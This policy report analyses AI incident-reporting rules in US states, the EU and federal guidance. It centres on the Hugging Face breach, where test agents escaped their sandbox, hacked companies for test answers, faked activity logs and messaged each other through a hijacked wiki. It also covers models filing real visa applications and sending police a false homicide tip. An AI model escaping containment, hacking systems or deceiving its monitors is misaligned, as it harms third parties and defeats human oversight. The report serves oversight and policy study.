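New York has been setting up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) to receive its incident reports. In September 2026, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office was only then hiring its first full-time employee. DIGIT opened an online portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

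The portal opened as a place for large developers to register, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) also describes it that way. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The act requires the office to set up a separate mechanism for reporting incidents. A developer that registers must name its owners and three contacts for officials, and pay a share of the office's running costs. One that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of registered developers.

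New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November. Her office had already invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially, which *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) described in September. This channel fills a gap because the RAISE Act, unlike the California and Illinois laws, has no whistleblower section.

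### What the states do with a report

Officials in all three states must review every incident report from a frontier developer. California and Illinois allow their officials to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies at its discretion and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

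The Attorney General is also the official who can sue the developer, and in Illinois the developer must send its report directly to that office. None of the three laws bars the use of a report in an enforcement case. A report could therefore help show that a large developer had broken its own published safety framework, which is a separate violation with its own penalty.

The public sees much less, because all three states exempt incident reports from requests under their public-records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by finding that publishing details from the reports could endanger people or hinder the handling of an incident. The exemptions are narrower than legal privilege, because none of the laws shields a report from a court. A person injured in an incident might still be able to get the report from the company in a lawsuit.

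Each state will give its governor and legislature an annual summary of incidents in anonymised and aggregated form. New York and Illinois will add other relevant safety information and any recommended changes to the law. Few companies train models of this size, so if a state receives only one report in a year, officials will struggle to describe the incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

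No state has to share the lessons of an incident with other developers. New York comes closest, because its office is allowed to make rules about post-incident information and about "sharing plans and protocols", which the act does not explain. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states learn from one another, but a developer whose own systems had the fault behind a reported incident would still hear about it only if an official decided to warn it.

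The three laws also allow for a future federal system. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and Illinois must do so if one qualifies. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's, though it would still have to send New York a copy of each report. A developer that makes this choice breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so otherwise voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it.

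### The two duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one incident duty for the makers of the most capable models and another for the makers of high-risk systems.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider, usually the developer, must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

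Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. A company that only uses such a system must tell the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

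Both articles rely on the same definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

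The EU definition is wider than the American one in some ways and narrower in others. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could cause a serious incident in the EU, but none of the three states would require a report. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring but hurt nobody, the incident might have to be reported in California, though it would not obviously meet the EU definition.

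The Act sets reporting deadlines in days only for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting commitment. Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still requires Meta to report without undue delay, but the company has to show another way that it does so.

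| Type of harm | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

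Deadlines under the Code run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline for cybersecurity breaches also applies when a model copies out its own weights. The requirement to report these breaches is the clearest contrast with the American laws, which do not require companies to report a theft that injures no one. Its scope is not entirely clear, however, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company whose weights were stolen without further harm could argue that it had no serious incident to report.

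The Code also requires far more than a short statement. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's part in it, and what the company has done in response. It must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An investigator could learn from these reports why an incident happened, but could not learn this from a report that met only the American minimum.

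### Which EU duties apply now

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The duty on high-risk systems was due to take effect in August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The deal postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. No system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so on this timetable the article's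 deadlines have no practical effect before December 2027.

### What EU authorities do with a report

Once Article 73 takes effect, a national authority that receives a report must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them. The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The American laws have no similar rule about preserving evidence.

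Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, but it does not give incident reports the blanket exemption from disclosure that the American states provide. Someone could ask the Commission for a report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, and the Commission could refuse on grounds such as commercial interests or a continuing investigation. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires a published summary of incidents or requires the authorities to share lessons with other developers.

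### Near misses and voluntary reports

No American state requires developers to report near misses as such, though a few fall under the deception category. Others might reach a state through a separate duty that requires large developers to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. One could mention an agent's failed attempt to get around its gateway, though perhaps months later and in a single line.

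The EU's Code of Practice mentions near misses only in connection with an incident that has already happened. A signatory that reports a serious incident should include any related patterns it has found while monitoring the model, which can include data on near misses. If no incident follows, the company has no duty to report the near misses.

All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials do not have to review these reports. The California and Illinois laws, unlike New York's, also encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider.

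A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss to a US state gets little protection. The public-records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents, and a near miss usually does not meet that definition. An exception for trade secrets or security might still keep the report private, but the incident-reporting laws do not guarantee it. They also do not bar the state from using a voluntary report in enforcement.

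The laws protect honest mistakes to some extent. They penalise large developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that gave an early warning and got some details wrong would therefore have a defence against the charge of misleading people, but not against the use of the accurate details against it.

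The EU is slightly more lenient towards companies that report their own violations. When national authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company itself notified them of the violation. Self-reporting might reduce the fine, but it is not a safe harbour. The Act does not specifically protect a company that voluntarily reports a near miss.

None of these laws gives sharing with other developers a formal role. A company that warns the other members of the Frontier Model Forum still has to file its report with the state, and the warning could be used against it. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief, and a detailed message to competitors would be good evidence that it had those facts when it sent the message. This somewhat supports the Forum's argument that legal exposure makes companies more guarded,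 although nobody has yet shown that this happens under these laws.

Employees also have some protection, but only when they report concerns to certain recipients. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to that list. Neither state includes outside evaluators, such as METR, or safety researchers at other developers.

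### The case for compulsion

The argument for these laws is that governments need information that companies hold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. Requiring companies to disclose evidence is meant to ease that dilemma. One co-author has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

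The California Legislature gave a more practical reason why reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. It found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

Companies also have reasons to hide the worst events. A developer that discloses that its model contributed to a death can expect lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, while much of the benefit goes to others. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to work less well for serious incidents than for minor ones. A legal duty also helps companies that would have disclosed anyway, because their competitors must do the same.

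It is less clear that the American penalties are large enough to overcome this reluctance. Suppose a company expects disclosure to cost it $20 million in lost contracts, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the state will find out if it stays silent. A $1 million fine then adds only $250,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, which adds $75 million. Many companies obey the law simply because it is the law, and an exposed cover-up can cost far more than the fine. Still, compliance with the American duty seems to depend heavily on the chance of being found out, and so on employees who are willing to talk and officials who are able to investigate.

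Mandatory reporting also covers only incidents that meet the legal definitions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first annual summary is not due until 2027, and it may show how many reports developers have filed since January 2026.

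## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. By then California's reporting law had been in force for six months, the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models for almost a year, and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement for sixteen months. Nobody was killed or injured, and the reporting laws are weakest for incidents of that kind.

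### From the first warnings to the full report

The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions, and it had confined the agents to a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained credentials and some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of this.

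Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company told users that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack and advised them to replace their access tokens. It had also informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face's notice. The next day its staff connected the activity to the breach and told Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

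That first statement gave little detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day.

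The August report revealed warnings that the July statement had not mentioned. In late May an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that the on-call staff then decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

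### Who learned of it, and whether the law required it

| Recipient | When | Did an AI incident law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | No |
| Owners of other affected services | OpenAI was notifying them by 28 July | No |
| The public | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | No |
| European Commission | Before OpenAI's public statement | Possibly |
| California | In contact with OpenAI by 10 August | No, according to state officials |
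| US and UK government AI institutes | By 10 August | No |
| Other developers | 21 July at the latest, from OpenAI's public statement | No |

California gave its position at a legislative hearing on 10 August, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also said that what the state knew about the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow gave no number and said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

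Snow did not explain the conclusion. Bauer-Kahan had summarised the law's thresholds as the developer's size and mass-scale harm, omitting the deception category, which Snow did not mention either. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address whether this incident fell into the deception category.

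The European statement is vaguer. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quoted a Commission official on 31 July as saying the Commission had been "informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally before they become public". If that is accurate, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of connecting its agents to the breach. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests that OpenAI had briefed it rather than filed a formal report under the AI Act. OpenAI may still have been required to file one, depending on whether the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applies when no other listed harm follows.

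OpenAI did file a formal EU report about a different incident. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters made the wiki incident public in September. OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face breach is therefore a poor guide to what it discloses in general, since Hugging Face had already announced that breach and was investigating it.

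### Applying California's fourth category

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the breach under the law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They quickly set aside the three categories that require actual harm, then examined each element of the fourth, deception.

The first condition was that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents could also have been using every available means to solve the task without hiding anything, and no information public in July showed whether they had tried to conceal their actions.

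The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception applies to tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and a hacking test is not necessarily designed to do that.

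Finally, the deception had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found this the hardest element to satisfy. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and the event fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law's definition. Better hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but most improvements in AI do the same.

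Evidence published since then strengthens the case for treating the event as reportable. Mission Local reported that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to mislead the people or systems monitoring them, the first element looks much easier to satisfy. For the third element, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. These agents did both, though on a far smaller scale than the definition requires. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. A regulator could reasonably argue that the event demonstrated increased risk, but a company could still reply that no one had shown how this breach could lead to a catastrophe.

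### A threshold that depends on the investigation

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions without the information a report should supply. "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information," they write. A state that wants to know whether a model deceived its developer must therefore wait for the developer to conclude that it did.

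The dates support them. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so if that counted as discovering a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. At the hearing six days later, John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, said the company could not yet give the event a "categorical legal or policy classification" because it was still investigating. Snow gave legislators a firm answer the same day. METR published its finding about the logs 16 days after the hearing.

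One reply to the objection is that the duty falls on the developer, which has the logs and can examine them before deciding whether to report. But OpenAI's investigators had billions of agent actions to review and needed outside help. A developer that searches less thoroughly is also less likely to find deception it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with duties that apply only after a company has assessed a risk, because without minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

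Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting trigger on what is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks. That could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed no one. This would produce more reports, some of them unimportant, but they argue that a wide trigger is manageable when the report is so short. If writing a report would get in the way of containing an incident, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later.

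Hugging Face's experience supports reporting in stages. It published a detailed timeline on 27 July and then had to correct how long the attack lasted and which third parties were involved, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes. If a law had demanded a full and final account within days, that account would have contained some of those errors.

The same uncertainty will exist in New York and Illinois from January. Their "reasonable belief" standard helps a little, but the developer still needs grounds to believe that all the elements are present.

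### What other developers learned

The most useful result of OpenAI's disclosure was that it prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that two of them had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. The earliest case dated from April, according to a comparison published by the radio station WDEZ.

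Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open after a misunderstanding, so the models had not escaped from anything. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told the California hearing that the company had since limited itself to tests without open internet access while it built better monitoring. The search therefore found a different fault from the one OpenAI had disclosed. A general description, that agents under test had reached a real company, was enough to prompt the search, so OpenAI did not have to publish a working attack.

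On 6 August Meta confirmed a similar incident, also involving a connection that Irregular had accidentally left open. Fortune (2026) noted that The Information, a technology news site, had reported it first. It is not clear when Meta found out. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter asking when it had found out and when it had told the organisations affected. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that no one had previously discovered or disclosed the incidents at other firms.

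When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

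OpenAI's August report added practical lessons for companies that run similar tests. The company normally monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not done so in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident. Under a new OpenAI rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

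### What the voluntary accounts left out

Many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena asked in July now have answers, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier signs. The main unanswered question is how well the company acted on those signs. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the internal observation in May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents.

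Anthropic's answers also had gaps. Its first reply did not address whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and the Office of Representative Casar repeated the question in a follow-up letter. Because the company was answering voluntarily, it could leave the question unanswered again.

Legal exposure may explain some of these limits. On 4 August fifteen State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing public reporting of the incident, and promised "decisive action to protect our citizens". California's attorney general also announced an investigation. The Forum says this kind of reaction discourages candour, yet OpenAI published its technical report three weeks after the letter. It withheld from the outside reviewers how it had handled the warnings, which is also what an attorney general would most want to examine. This is consistent with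 a fear of liability but does not prove it. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment.

### Failures of the rules and failures of sharing

As officials read it, California's rule failed because the breach did not trigger the reporting requirement. Even if it had, the state might have learned little, because OpenAI had already published more on 21 July than the law requires in a report. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

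In Europe the information did reach an authority quickly. The weakness was that EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's publication, which Guru credited at the hearing, and no regulator had to pass the information on.

Sharing among developers failed earlier, between late May and mid-July. The Forum's agreement covers models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, so OpenAI could have warned the other members after the alert of 27 June. Anthropic might then have started its search more than three weeks sooner. No such warning is publicly known, but the exchange is confidential, so OpenAI could have sent one. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about one flaw on 6 July, but the agents then used another. Hugging Face, which is not a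 member of the Forum, had to publish its notice without knowing whose agents had attacked it. If it had been able to send technical traces of the attack privately to every large developer, it might have identified OpenAI before 20 July.

Reluctance to share was probably not the main cause of the silence in June. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, even though another team had seen signs of it in May. If so, they could not have warned others about it.

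Neither mandatory reporting nor information sharing was likely to protect Hugging Face in time. Even if the alert of 27 June had been reportable in California, a developer using its full 15 days could have filed on 12 July, a day after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. A warning to other AI companies would have helped them check their own tests, but OpenAI's agents would have kept running. Stopping the test could have prevented the breach, and that decision was part of OpenAI's own incident response.

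## Voluntary notification of the US government since October 2026

The United States has no broad federal law on reporting AI incidents. In October 2026, federal officials set out what they expect of AI developers in two documents that do not quite agree. On 9 October, the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling and reporting incidents.

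Both documents use the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI". The term covers AI agents that companies already run.

### The ten practices

The guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST writes technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. They sort the practices into five stages:

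| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
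| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The first seven practices cover preventing and responding to incidents. The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task needs. Network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway and, where possible, reach only approved addresses. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The forgotten access key in the invented case is one such misconfiguration.

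In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes where companies test AI models. Johnson also reported that the agencies want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At OpenAI, on-call staff made such a decision two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

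A useful report depends on this earlier work. According to Hoefer, the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A company that has done all this has most of what an investigator or another developer would want to read. The "short and plain statement" that satisfies the state laws would contain far less.

### What counts as a control incident or a near miss

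The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises human oversight or the operator's limits, including implicit limits. An action may therefore count even if nobody thought to forbid it.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows commands that someone hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat this as primarily a control incident, because an outsider gave the instruction. The same goes for a model in which someone planted a backdoor.

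NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. An agent could also cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm when it should not.

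The NSA's press release summarizes the guidance too narrowly, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). Under the guidance, an incident need not affect anyone outside the company. If an agent switched off its monitor inside a sandbox and did nothing else, that would probably count as an incident under the guidance, but a reader of the press release might conclude that there was nothing to report. Developers should follow the guidance, since it gives the formal definition.

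A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The invented case easily meets this test. If the agent had only read the access key, the company would have to judge whether misuse of the key was foreseeable.

Companies also have to decide what counts as "significant". The agencies advise each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could see the same behaviour and only one might report it, which would make the number of reports a less reliable way to compare companies.

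### The three reporting practices

The first of the reporting practices, and the eighth overall, is coordinating with affected parties. It makes sense to start there because the organisation whose system an agent has reached may have something to repair, such as a stolen password to cancel or a false record to delete. That organisation also holds evidence the developer lacks, so the two need to share information with each other. The agencies advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel at each large developer would have been useful to Hugging Face in July.

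Such a channel only helps people who suspect that an AI agent is involved. A clerk who receives an odd form has little reason to contact an AI company, so the developer usually has to make contact first in less obvious incidents.

Hoefer writes that the guidance's ninth practice, notifying government, creates channels for sharing information about both incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. This goes beyond the state laws, so the company in the invented case could tell the agencies about its forgotten key even though California would not require a report. The agencies could then look for the same pattern in other companies' reports and revise their advice. Hoefer adds that such reports, taken together, could show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

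The tenth practice is sharing information publicly, which reaches developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, independent researchers, and people who never knew that an agent had used their systems. A company could publish a description as general as OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face breach and give the technical details only to the affected party and the agencies.

The three practices therefore combine incident reporting and information sharing, which the Forum defines separately. A notice to the government is a voluntary incident report, while the exchange with an affected party and the public account are closer to information sharing. A company would use the same facts for all three, and what it writes for one audience may later reach another.

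### The White House demand

The task force was less tentative than the agencies. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They called it "a critical national security obligation" and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Companies must also repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and take steps to prevent a repeat.

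*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. The demand applied to all AI companies and to "incidents involving their models", which the statement did not define. Read literally, the phrase would cover both a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund and an agent that broke into a hospital.

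The statement cited no law or regulation as its basis. It referred to a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading AI companies, whose chief executives had signed an accord with President Trump in September. Trump has called that accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The phrase suggests that nobody expects a court to enforce the accord, and a company that did not sign it has not made even a moral commitment. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face for failing to notify it.

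On this evidence, the demand has no legal force of its own, and notifying the federal government of an AI incident remains voluntary. The demand is still not easy to refuse, because an AI company may want contracts from one of the task force's leaders and fear an investigation by another. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The government could also make the demand enforceable, for example by writing it into contracts with companies that sell it AI.

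### The unfinished federal process

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from the meeting. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

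Michael is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It will therefore cover more than the agencies' guidance does. A jailbreak, for instance, is not primarily a control incident, because a person instructs the model to misbehave. As of early December, the task force does not appear to have announced a finished system, so a developer that wants to comply has only the three agencies' channels and the task force's general demand to go by.

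Michael's system could produce more reports than officials can investigate. Johnson reported that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. A thousand escapes between June and August would mean about eleven reports a day from escapes alone. The system will therefore need either a threshold for reporting or a way to sort urgent notices from routine ones. The agencies' definitions would be a sensible starting point, but "significant" would need a more precise definition.

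It is also unclear who should file a report when several companies are involved. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists areas that need further work, including incident information sharing and how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and divide responsibility.

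Unclear responsibility itself hinders sharing, because each company can assume that another will send the warning. Responsibility was unclear in several of the summer's incidents. For example, either Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular could have reported the break-ins that followed from the connection Irregular left open. Logs can also be split between companies, and NIST also lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work. The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face breach, so participants could not draw on the cases that have since made these questions urgent.

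### The visa applications and the false police tip

The task force made its demand after Anthropic voluntarily disclosed incidents of its own. These included visa applications that one of its models filed on the State Department's real website when the practice copy of the form failed to load. The department said that it processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised its systems.

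This fits the definition of a control incident well. No attacker was involved, and the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process without its operator intending it to. It is less clearly a cybersecurity incident, since the form was open to anyone, but NIST's definition includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, so a strict reader could apply both labels. Restricting the model to a list of approved web addresses that left out the State Department's site would probably have prevented the applications.

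In a separate incident, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The agencies give unauthorised communication with an outside party as an example of what a control incident can involve. The tip could do harm without breaching a computer system, because detectives might spend time on it or question an innocent person.

Three dates matter in each case: when the model acted, when Anthropic noticed and when it told those affected.

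| Incident | Occurred | Anthropic detected it | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

The police criticised what they called a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The first visa application went unnoticed for at least three and a half months, and the State Department learned of it within about two and a half weeks of its discovery.

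A demand for immediate disclosure can shorten only the second of these periods. That period could have been shorter, because even if the discovery came as late as 30 September, the State Department heard more than a week later. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have passed by 3 October, although neither incident seems to meet that state's definition. Even an immediate report would have reached the State Department months after the first application.

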